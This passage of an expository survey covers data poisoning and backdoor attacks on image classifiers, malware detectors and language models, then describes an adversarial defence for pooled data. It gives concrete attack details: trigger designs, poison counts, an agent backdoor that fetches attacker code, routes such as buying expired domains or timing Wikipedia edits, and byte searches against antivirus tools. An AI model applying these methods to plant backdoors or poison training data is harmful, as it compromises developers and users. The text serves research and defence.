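α is the trigger's share of the blended image. The attack's success rate rises with α, so an attacker can use a small α in the training images, where someone might notice the trigger, and a large one after training. In a face-recognition system with about 600,000 training photographs, 115 blended ones gave a success rate above 80 per cent. The attacker knew neither the victim's network nor its training data.

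An attacker who stands in front of a camera cannot blend an image into the whole picture, so Chen and colleagues also used glasses as the trigger. With 57 poisoned photographs, about 0.01 per cent of the training set, the system misidentified more than 90 per cent of faces wearing a certain pair of purple sunglasses as the target person. But the training set covered 1,283 people, with fewer than 500 pictures each on average, so the poison would have made up about a tenth of the pictures labelled as the target person.

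Gao and colleagues used more poison in their own tests on CIFAR-10. Without any defence, an attack that put a patch on 1 per cent of the training images succeeded 100 per cent of the time, and one that blended a cartoon cat into 5 per cent of them succeeded 98 per cent of the time.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Both methods leave wrong labels in the training set, which a defender can look for. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on each of 50,000 training images, 100 of them poisoned. Among the 300 images with the highest loss, about 20 were poisoned, and a person could see that their labels were wrong.

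An attacker might try to avoid this by stamping only images that already belong to the intended class. Turner and colleagues found that this approach mostly failed. Even when they stamped a quarter of a class, the success rate exceeded 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes. If a model can recognise a bird from the rest of the picture, it can classify the image correctly in training without learning the trigger.

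Turner and colleagues therefore made the pictures harder to recognise before adding the trigger. They used projected gradient descent, the same routine that finds harmful changes in adversarial training, to alter each image until a separate model did badly on it. They kept the changes small enough that a person still saw a bird. The trigger then became the easiest clue to the label. With 75 of these images, the attack's success rate exceeded 50 per cent for half of the classes. During training, the loss on the poisoned images stayed high whenever they removed the trigger, so the model had learned the trigger and not the birds.

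Plain stamping may work better than these results suggest. Gao and colleagues stamped 0.5 per cent of the CIFAR-10 training images, all from the intended class and correctly labelled, and the backdoor worked every time. They attacked a single class and used a different network, which may explain the difference.

According to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024), clean-label backdoors generally need more poison than mislabelled ones and succeed less often. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022), however, alters only 0.05 per cent of the training set, and the attacker needs to know only some typical examples of the intended class. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a variant that plants a backdoor by feature collision, in which the poisons have nearly the same features as images with the trigger, so the trigger need not appear in the training set. The survey *Backdoor Attacks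 and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) still counts clean-label poisons among the most troublesome threats, because they get past simple label checks.

### What success depends on

In their later paper on defence, Geiping and colleagues give the general rule that an attacker can predict a poison's effect more easily when the victim's training procedure is simpler. A victim who retrains only the last layer of a public network is the easiest target, because the attacker can download the same network and compute the same features. A victim who fine-tunes, adjusting all the layers of a trained network, can change those features. Training from scratch produces features that the attacker has never seen.

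An attacker who does not know which network the victim uses can make poisons that work on several networks at once, as in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019). This method did little against victims who trained from scratch, succeeding in less than 1 per cent of trials in a CIFAR-10 benchmark. Backdoors with wrong labels depend much less on guessing the victim's network, since any network that fits the training set has to learn the trigger.

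Data augmentation, the common practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images, can also decide whether an attack succeeds. Gradient matching succeeded in every trial when the victim did not use augmentation, but in only 32.5 per cent when the victim used it and the attacker had not allowed for it. When the attacker simulated augmentation while making the poison, the success rate rose to 91 per cent. Turner and colleagues found that augmentation made a trigger in one corner of the image useless. But when they put the trigger in all four corners, the attack worked better with augmentation than without it.

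The attack's success also depends on which network the victim trains. With ε = 8, poison that Geiping and colleagues made on a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45 per cent of trials on that network, 36 per cent on the similar MobileNet-V2 and 8 per cent on the less similar VGG11. Making the poison on all three kinds of network at once raised the figure for VGG11 to 35 per cent. Geiping and colleagues also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model of undisclosed design on data the customer uploads. The resulting model gave the target the attacker's label in one run out of five.

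Larger changes make an attack stronger but easier to see. When Turner and colleagues made their trigger fainter, they needed about 300 images instead of 75, or 0.6 per cent of the training set. An attacker who can use a bolder trigger on the finished model recovers much of the lost strength. Wherever the faint trigger worked more than 20 per cent of the time, the full-strength one worked almost every time.

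### Why a model has room for a backdoor

A backdoored model does well on clean data, which would normally suggest that it had learned the right rule. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain how it can also have learned the attacker's rule. Ordinary inputs often fill only part of the space of possible inputs, so a model with spare capacity can follow the correct rule in that part and the attacker's rule elsewhere.

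Their theory covers problems with two labels, +1 and −1. Let 𝓗 be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, h* the correct classifier, and 𝒟 the distribution of ordinary inputs. The memorisation capacity is the largest number k for which there are k non-empty, non-overlapping sets of inputs X₁, …, X_k with the following property. For every way of assigning labels b₁, …, b_k to these sets, 𝓗 contains a classifier ĥ such that

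$$\hat{h}(x)=b_i\ \text{ for all } x\in X_i,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat{h}(x)=h^*(x)\big]=1$$

A model may be able to give certain sets of inputs any labels and still classify ordinary inputs correctly. A backdoor needs only one such set, made up of the inputs that the attacker gets by adding the trigger. Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack exists if the model has the capacity for at least one such set, and that no backdoor attack can succeed if it has the capacity for none.

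Suppose a spam filter computes x₁ + w·x₂ and accepts a message if the result is positive. The number x₁ summarises the message's ordinary content, and lies between 1 and 3 for wanted mail and between −3 and −1 for spam. The number x₂ is 1 if the message contains a certain odd string of characters, which no ordinary message does, and 0 otherwise. The weight w therefore has no effect on ordinary mail. The filter rejects spam containing the string when w = 0 and accepts it when w = 4. Since the filter can give these messages either label, its memorisation capacity is at least 1. An attacker who adds enough spam containing the string to the training data, labelled as wanted mail, makes training produce a large w. In general, if ordinary inputs fill only s of the d dimensions available to a linear classifier, its memorisation capacity is at least d − s, which is 2 − 1 = 1 here.

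If plenty of ordinary mail contained the string, that mail would keep w small and the string would not work as a trigger. Manoj and Blum prove a similar result for linear classifiers whose ordinary inputs spread out in every direction. More flexible classifiers can have spare capacity even then. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the correct label changes once along the line. A classifier that can change its label five times can memorise at least two extra points, because each point takes one change to switch the label and another to switch it back.

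The theory also explains why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. The number that guarantees success depends on how complex the set of classifiers is and how reliable the backdoor should be, not on the number of clean examples. But the theory assumes that the poisoned examples are mislabelled and that training finds a classifier with no errors on the poisoned training set, so it does not predict how many poisoned examples a particular neural network will need. Manoj and Blum also use the theory to work out when adversarial training can reveal a backdoor.

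Even simple models can have enough capacity to learn a backdoor. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a white square in the corner of small pictures of digits and clothing and trained three kinds of classifier, none of them a neural network. The backdoor worked between 96.7 and 100 per cent of the time, and clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. The corner of such a picture is usually blank, so the square resembles the string that no ordinary message contains. However, Khan and Abusaqer poisoned 5 to 20 per cent of the data, so their results do not show whether a smaller share would have been enough.

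### Malware detectors that learn from antivirus labels

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, applied targeted poisoning to malware detectors. The detectors' training labels often come from antivirus programs, through services such as VirusTotal. These programs rely heavily on short, telltale byte sequences, while a machine-learning detector usually classifies the file as a whole. Changing a few bytes can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict but leave the file almost the same for the detector.

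To find the bytes that make an antivirus program flag a malicious file, the attacker overwrites part of the file, checks whether the program still flags it, and narrows the search until one byte remains. This takes about 19 scans per byte. Overwriting the bytes found this way made 13 antivirus programs miss 91 per cent of malicious files on average. The attacker can also copy such bytes into a harmless program so that antivirus programs flag it as malicious, which worked on 10 of the 13.

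The attacker then makes up to 100 slightly different versions of each altered file and uploads them. If a developer collects them, the training set will contain many near-copies of the target with the wrong label. The luggage attacker had to avoid a direct method much like this one, but it works here because software assigns the labels. The attacker does not need to know anything about the detector.

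Yang and colleagues tested the attack on eight detectors, using a dataset of 241,070 Windows programs and the combined labels of all 13 antivirus programs. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets. With a poisoning rate of 0.06 per cent per target, the detectors misclassified 92.08 per cent of the targets on average. But the training set contained the poison for all 60 targets at once, which made up 3.7 per cent of the data. When the total poisoning rate was 0.955 per cent, the success rate was 82.08 per cent.

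They also poisoned the data for one target at a time, which better shows what a single attack would need. Five poisoned files, or 0.004 per cent of the training set, made half of the eight detectors accept the malicious program WannaCry, and 100 files made all of them accept it. The detectors' average score on clean files fell by at most 0.15 percentage points in any of these experiments. The attack kept most of its success against six existing defences.

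The attack on harmless software also looks feasible outside the laboratory. When Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless programs to VirusTotal, the average number of antivirus programs that flagged them as malicious rose from 0 to about 26. Developers commonly treat a file as malicious at about 10. For altered malware, the average fell only from 52 to 29, still far too many for a "benign" label. The attack depends on developers collecting the uploaded files. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers look for groups of very similar files and limit how many they use, which would remove much of the poison if the search caught the variants.

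## How many poisoned examples a language model needs to see

Studies of image classifiers usually report the amount of poison as a share of the training set, such as 0.1 or 1 per cent. If poisoning a language model also required a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Their size would not protect them if poisoning required a fixed number of examples, and the extra text would give attackers more places to insert those examples.

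Developers train a language model in two stages, and attackers may be able to reach the data for either. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in billions or trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer trains it on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

### A near-constant number of documents

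Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computation efficiently. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice that amount of text. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set and ran every combination three times.

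The poison taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues tested this by having each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, then comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, so it is low for ordinary prose and very high for random tokens. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, so the threshold for this attack lies somewhere between those two numbers of documents.

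The poisoned documents averaged about 1,680 tokens, and the largest model trained on 20 tokens for each of its 13 billion parameters. The poison's share of its training data was therefore

$$\frac{250\times 1{,}680}{20\times 13{,}000{,}000{,}000}=\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.0000016=0.00016\%$$

The poison was about 22 times more dilute in the largest model's training data than in the smallest model's, but it worked about as well. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at about the same point in training, after they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents. This was clearest in the runs with 500 poisoned documents.

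### Density, order and later clean training

Souly and colleagues also ran tests that needed less compute on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved at many points during pretraining. They resumed training from one of these copies and planted a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned examples within a batch from 10 to 50 per cent, and put poison in every batch, every second batch or every fifth. The overall poisoning rate ranged from 0.1 to 5 per cent, but the backdoor's success rate was similar across runs after the same number of poisoned examples.

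The model needed to see somewhat more poisoned examples in total when each poisoned batch contained many of them. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses many examples in one update. A real attacker's documents would probably be spread thinly through the training set, so this effect would offer little protection.

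The researchers also started the poisoning after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 batches. With the learning rate (the size of each update) held constant, four batches of pure poison gave a high success rate at all three points, however much clean text the model had already seen. But each batch held 1,024 sequences, so four batches contained about 4,000 poisoned ones. The figure of 250 applies to one attack with widely scattered poison, and other attacks can need many more examples.

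Further training on clean text weakened the German backdoor slowly. Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 steps after the last poisoned example. How quickly the backdoor weakened depended on how they had arranged the poisoned examples, but they had too few runs to find a pattern.

### The same test in fine-tuning

For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues chose a more dangerous behaviour. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refused harmful requests, to comply with them whenever a trigger was present. The total number of examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000, and success again depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned ones. They fitted this formula to the results:

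$$\text{attack success rate}\approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. To succeed half the time, an attacker would need about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit about as well, so these numbers describe a trend within the range they tested and may not hold beyond it.

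They found a similar pattern when they used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rate passed 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. The learning rate mattered much more than the size of the dataset. Raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20, so the number is constant only when the training settings stay the same.

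The order of the examples mattered too. Poison worked best when it was spread evenly through the Llama data. When all of it came first, training on about 100,000 clean examples afterwards erased almost all of the backdoor. Poison at the end worked if there were at least 100 poisoned examples and the learning rate stayed constant. It failed when the learning rate fell towards zero, as it does in many training runs.

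For every harmful request with the trigger and a compliant answer, the training set in the Llama experiment also contained a harmful request without the trigger and a refusal. Only the number of harmless, unrelated examples varied independently of the number of poisoned ones. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data hardly weakens this backdoor, but not what happens when the ratio of refusals to poisoned examples changes.

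### How far the gibberish test reaches

Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish for their main test, partly because they could measure its effect during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study then, because a model without safety training continues harmful text anyway. Researchers would have to put every model through post-training before they could tell whether the backdoor worked.

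Gibberish is also unusually simple to learn, because the model has to do the same thing after the trigger whatever the prompt is about. A backdoor that inserts a security flaw into a program would have to produce different code each time, and may need many more examples. The German backdoor is somewhat more demanding than gibberish, and the Llama one is dangerous, but the attacker in the Llama experiment had access to the fine-tuning data. The pretraining experiments are therefore good evidence that a few hundred documents can make a model fail on command, but they do not establish that a few hundred could make a finished assistant do something worse.

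Post-training might also remove such a backdoor. Souly and colleagues simulated this by training their German-switching models to answer German questions in English. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30 per cent, and a similar procedure brought it close to zero on Pythia. These examples discouraged exactly the behaviour the attacker wanted, but a real developer would not know what to discourage. Attempts to remove a learned backdoor by adversarial training face the same difficulty.

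### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, carried out the whole process with a much more harmful behaviour. They studied agents, which are language models that perform tasks by running commands on a computer. Their attacker can add text to the pretraining data but knows nothing about the rest of the training. The attacker wants the finished agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server when it encounters a trigger. Because the attacker can change that program at any time, the backdoor gives them lasting control over the user's machine.

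The experiment used models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1 per cent was poison. Every model then went through clean post-training in three steps: training on example answers, training on human preferences about safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. One type of trigger was ordinary text that could appear naturally in a request from a user at the targeted organisation. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page.

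The agent attempted each of about 1,000 test requests 32 times. The table shows the share of requests on which at least one attempt produced the malicious command, and the share of all attempts that did. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Model size | Ordinary text, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary text, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
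|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 attempts because a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. For one user making one request, the 50.9 per cent figure is more relevant. The successes cluster on certain requests. If every request with the rare string had the same 1.8 per cent chance per attempt, the attack would have succeeded at least once in 32 attempts on about 44 per cent of requests. It did so on only 10.5 per cent, so the attack seems to have had almost no chance of working on most requests.

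Post-training did not remove the ordinary-text backdoor from the largest model. The backdoor's success rate over 32 attempts was 92.0 per cent after the first step, 91.3 after the second and 92.7 after the third. It had averaged only 30.2 per cent straight after pretraining, probably because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning. The poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 per cent for a clean one. After post-training, they produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples without the trigger, while clean models never produced it.

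The results varied widely, however. Among the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters, success with ordinary text ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 per cent. Wording the poisoned documents in a different style reduced success on the largest model from 92.7 to 3.2 per cent, with the same amount of poison.

The attack also used far more poison than the gibberish backdoor. In Hu and colleagues' corpus, 0.1 per cent is about 500,000 short documents. When they tried 250 documents, the attack never succeeded at any of the three model sizes. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 per cent of requests, counting all 32 attempts. It never produced the command on the same requests without the trigger.

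### Why the two results can both hold

Souly and colleagues found that the same number of poisoned documents worked at every model size, and Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable when the share of poisoned documents was fixed. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, the amount of clean text mostly grew with the model. Hu and colleagues changed only the size of the model and trained all three sizes on the same amount of text, so each saw the same number of poisoned documents as well as the same share.

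Larger models generally learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest this could offset some of the dilution of poisoned examples as models and datasets grow together. But in their tests, doubling or halving the clean text for the smaller models hardly affected the result, so there was little dilution to offset. Hu and colleagues also measured the attack's success after post-training, and larger models may be better at retaining a rare association through that stage.

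Hu and colleagues' smaller runs fit neither rule well. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the attack succeeded on 0.6 per cent of requests for the smallest model, 20.8 per cent for the middle one and 0.8 per cent for the largest. The poisoning rates were about 0.07, 0.025 and 0.01 per cent respectively. Each success rate comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

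In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied an attack without a trigger, meant to make a model favour one company over a rival. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how often each gave a higher probability to the answer that favoured the attacker's company. Before post-training, the effect seems to follow the number of poisoned tokens more closely than their share of the training data. A 65-million-parameter model with a poisoning rate of 0.01 per cent was trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens, and its preference shifted by 9.5 percentage points. A 709-million-parameter model with a tenth of that rate was trained on about 284,000, and its preference shifted by 11.1 points.

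After clean fine-tuning, Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the shift, the reverse of Hu and colleagues' pattern. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it, while the two largest kept less than 15 per cent. A possible explanation is that fine-tuning changes how a model answers ordinary questions but doesn't affect a hidden trigger. The studies also used different poison, model sizes and post-training, so it is unclear which difference was responsible. Hu and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that every kind of poison lasts longer in a larger model.

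For some attacks, the share of poisoned examples in the training data does matter. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) used fine-tuning to give models a hidden liking for a chosen subject. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, which is the same share. The poisoned behaviour in this test had no trigger, so the clean examples may have pulled the model back towards its normal answers. Clean text does much less to correct a backdoor if it never contains the trigger.

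The poisoned share of the training data is also the natural measure when an attacker wants to make the whole model worse. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how perplexity on clean text rises with that share. The damage also depends on the model's size and on how far training has progressed.

### When clean data makes the poison work

In the experiments so far, clean data either weakened the poison or had no effect on it. But Clarke and colleagues found cases in which the poison had almost no effect without clean data. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a certain user name. The lists contained no German. When they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users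 without the instruction. The retrained model answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

The extra training steps do not explain this. Training on the poisoned lists alone for equally long produced no German answers, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced them at most 4 per cent of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, success peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent were poisoned and was zero when all or none were.

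Clarke and colleagues' regression model, in which clean examples help the model to link the behaviour to the trigger, gives a formula for the strength of the backdoor:

$$L=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

L is the fraction of the unwanted trait that the model shows when the trigger is present. The numbers of poisoned and clean examples are n_p and n_c, and q measures how similar the clean examples are to the poisoned task, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constant a is the penalty on changing what the model associates with the task, and c is the penalty on changing what it associates with the trigger. Because c is much larger than a, the model associates the trait with the task when there is no clean data.

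The formula roughly reproduces the experiment when a = 50 and c = 1,500, the values Clarke and colleagues chose for illustration. For 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3 per cent. With 100,000 closely matching clean examples, the last term shrinks from 30 to 0.015 and L rises to 76 per cent. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3 per cent.

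The formula also suggests why Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples needed stayed constant. When there is plenty of relevant clean data, the last term almost disappears and L depends almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Even the smallest model's pretraining data may contain enough ordinary text for this to happen. This is a conjecture, since Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining and their formula leaves out much of how a neural network learns.

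More clean data could not make up for too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the German backdoor. Once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding clean data weakened the backdoor again. Gemma-3-4b-it learned the backdoor without any clean data when trained on about 50,000 poisoned lists.

The poisoning depended on clean data that resembled the poisoned examples. When Clarke and colleagues replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German answers disappeared. When they replaced half, the rate of German answers fell from 33.6 per cent to 28.4 or 10.4 per cent, depending on who had written the replacement answers.

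The same effect appeared with harmful behaviour, though it was smaller. Qwen3-8B was trained on examples of cheating on tasks, each with a prompt that asked the model only to satisfy the grader. On unrelated questions with that prompt, 6.7 per cent of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before this training. When 80 per cent of the training examples were honest answers under a normal prompt, the figure rose to 15.7 per cent. It stayed at 4.5 per cent when the test used the normal prompt.

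These experiments used small models, mostly with a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added parameters. Even so, they show a weakness in a common precaution. A developer who receives a dataset from a supplier might test it by fine-tuning a model on it alone, find nothing wrong and then mix it with similar data. The mixture could create a backdoor that the test could not have found.

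### Reaching web-scale training data

Most of these experiments assume that the attacker's examples are already in the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to get them there. One relies on the fact that many large image datasets are lists of links and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Some of the links point to expired domains, and anyone who buys one of these domains can serve different pictures to later downloaders. For $60, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01 per cent of the 400 million images in LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

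Carlini and colleagues tested this by replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 per cent of the images, in their own copy of the dataset. The model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture in 60 per cent of trials. Since an attacker could not change the captions, the researchers picked pictures whose captions already suited the attack.

An attacker can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but developers train on snapshots that Wikipedia takes on a published schedule. An attacker who can predict when the snapshot process will reach a certain article can edit it just before. The edit then stays in the snapshot even after a volunteer removes it from the live page.

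Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains to poison two of the datasets and found none. They proposed publishing a digital fingerprint of every picture so that downloaders could detect changes. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted this, but three newer datasets they checked had no fingerprints. For Wikipedia, they suggested taking snapshots in random order or waiting for moderators to correct recent edits.

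Graf and colleagues have since estimated how often public comments would reach a training set. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4 per cent. In a simulation, 71.9 per cent of the comments they inserted survived the conversion of web pages to plain text, and about 5.5 per cent of those then passed the filters of an open training pipeline. An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13 per cent chance of success (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

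At that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training data. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and consider this feasible with automated commenting. But treating these pages as equivalent to Souly and colleagues' 250 documents favours the attacker. The comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments would contain only a small fraction as much poisoned text. Graf and colleagues also did not post on real websites, many of which block automated comments.

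The agent backdoor looks much harder to plant this way. At the same rate, an attacker would need to attempt nearly 400 million pages to plant 500,000 documents. Attackers could use other routes, such as publishing whole websites, but the most successful version of the agent backdoor still needs far more access than the gibberish backdoor.

The type of poison also affects whether it reaches the model. Some developers use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish poison but preserved about two thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's opinions. Online advertisements were a poor route because their content did not appear in the plain text. To block poison in comments, developers could strip comments from pages before training, or compare snapshots of a page over time and treat new user-written text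 with suspicion.

### Poison that filters miss

Filtering works best when poisoned examples look unusual, as gibberish does. Draganov and colleagues made poison that looked like ordinary, helpful answers and tested it against 11 defences that inspect or alter the data. One defence gave a language model the attacker's goal and method and had it remove suspicious examples. Another reworded every answer. The defences weakened the attack in some cases, but none stopped it consistently. Some of the same filters removed every poisoned example in tests with older attacks, so poor filters alone don't explain the failure.

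Developers therefore have reason to look for defences that act during training, which may limit what the model learns from poisoned examples without having to identify them first.

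## Training the model against a network that guesses who supplied the data

Hayes and Ohrimenko's defence for pooled data relies on a dishonest bank's records containing a link between an attribute and a label that the other banks' records lack. If the joint model learns this link, its outputs will probably look different on the dishonest bank's records. The server therefore trains the model so that its outputs do not reveal which bank supplied a record.

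### Two networks with opposed aims

The classifier, f, takes a record and outputs a score for each label. A second network, g, receives only these scores and outputs the probability that each party supplied the record. Training improves g's guesses and penalises f whenever those guesses are right.

The idea comes from particle physics. Louppe and colleagues wanted to classify the debris of particle collisions, using training data that depended on quantities physicists do not know exactly. Statisticians call a result a pivot if its distribution does not depend on such an unknown quantity. Louppe and colleagues designed their training to make a classifier's output a pivot. Hayes and Ohrimenko put the identity of the party in place of the unknown quantity. Their objective is

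$$\min_{\theta_f}\;\max_{\theta_g}\;\; c\,L_g-L_f$$

$$L_f=\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(y\mid x,\theta_f)\big],\qquad L_g=\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(q\mid f(x),\theta_g)\big]$$

Here x is a record, y is its label and q is the party that supplied it, and θ_f and θ_g are the two networks' parameters. L_f is the average logarithm of the probability that f gives to the correct label, and L_g is the same average for g and the correct party. Both are at most 0 and rise as the networks improve. The weight c sets how much of f's accuracy to trade for hiding the party. Hayes and Ohrimenko used c = 3, and training converged on all their datasets.

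Suppose ten parties supply equal numbers of records. If f's outputs reveal nothing about who supplied a record, g can do no better than assign each party a probability of 0.1, so L_g is about −2.3. If g could assign the right party a probability of 0.5 every time, L_g would be about −0.7, and with c = 3 the penalty on f would rise by 4.8. On a task with four labels, better accuracy could never offset that increase, because giving every label equal probability raises L_f by only 1.4 compared with a perfect prediction.

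In Louppe and colleagues' procedure, the program alternates between the two networks:

1. It keeps f fixed, runs a batch of records through it, and updates g to name the right parties more often. It does this several times with new batches.
2. It keeps g fixed and makes one update to f, which improves f's labels and worsens g's guesses.
3. It returns to the first step.

Hayes and Ohrimenko tried two versions of f's loss. The first, f′, follows the objective above and lowers the probability that g gives to the true party. The second, f″, pushes g's output towards an equal probability for every party by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They used f′ by default and f″ against several colluding parties, where they considered it more suitable. A likely reason is that f′ can lower the true party's probability just by shifting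 it to another colluder, which doesn't hide the group.

### Results against the published attack

Hayes and Ohrimenko contaminated 10 per cent of the pooled records in the Adult and Credit Card datasets and 5 per cent in News20. They compared a defended joint model, an undefended joint model, and a local model trained on one victim's records. On all three datasets, the defended model had the highest validation accuracy, and its contamination accuracy was much lower than the undefended model's. On Adult, its contamination accuracy stayed close to the local model's regardless of how many records the attacker falsified. This was also true when the attacker linked race to high education instead of low education.

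They also let the attacker control between one and nine of the ten parties in Adult, with the falsified records spread among them at random. The defence still lowered contamination accuracy when seven parties were malicious. But the falsified records always made up 5 or 10 per cent of the pool, so each malicious party had fewer of them when there were more malicious parties. At 10 per cent, each of seven parties would falsify about 286 of its 2,000 records. The attribute would still be more common in their data than in an honest party's, and g could detect that difference.

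Collusion also weakened Rose and colleagues' tracing tool. The tool identified the malicious party in 83 per cent of cases when one party planted a backdoor in a text classifier with the BadNets method, but only 34 per cent of the malicious parties when four did.

Real organisations seldom hold similar data, so Hayes and Ohrimenko also divided Adult by occupation among nine parties. The defence lowered validation accuracy only from 71.5 to 70.9 per cent. They then trained a new network to identify the party from the finished model's outputs. It was correct 64.2 per cent of the time without the defence and 19.3 per cent with it, compared with 11.1 per cent for random guessing. Because none of the data was contaminated, this test does not show whether the defence can separate an attacker's false link from real differences between honest parties.

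### What the theorem proves

The defence also has a proof, which uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(Q) is the uncertainty about the party, Q, before seeing the model's outputs, F, and H(Q|F) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the two are equal, the outputs contain no information about the party.

The first part of the proof comes from Louppe and colleagues. For any given f, the best possible g outputs the true probability of each party given f's scores, so L_g equals −H(Q|F). The objective for f then satisfies

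$$-L_f-c\,H(Q\mid F)\;\ge\;H(Y\mid X)-c\,H(Q)$$

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains even for someone who has seen the whole record. No classifier can make −L_f smaller than H(Y|X), and H(Q|F) cannot exceed H(Q). A classifier that reaches the bound is therefore as accurate as possible, and its outputs are independent of the party. (Hayes and Ohrimenko's version of this result omits two minus signs: with their definitions, L_f and L_g should equal −H(Y|X) and −H(Q) at the solution.)

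The second part is Hayes and Ohrimenko's own. They describe the contaminated data by a variable Z and assume that H(Z|Q) = 0, which means that the party's identity completely determines Z. If the outputs are also independent of the party, then

$$H(F)=H(F\mid Q)\le H(F\mid Z)\le H(F)$$

The equality holds because F and Q are independent. The first inequality holds because anyone who knows Q also knows Z, so knowing Q leaves no more uncertainty about F than knowing Z does. The second holds because learning Z cannot increase the average uncertainty about F. Both ends of the chain are the same, so H(F|Z) equals H(F) and the outputs are independent of Z.

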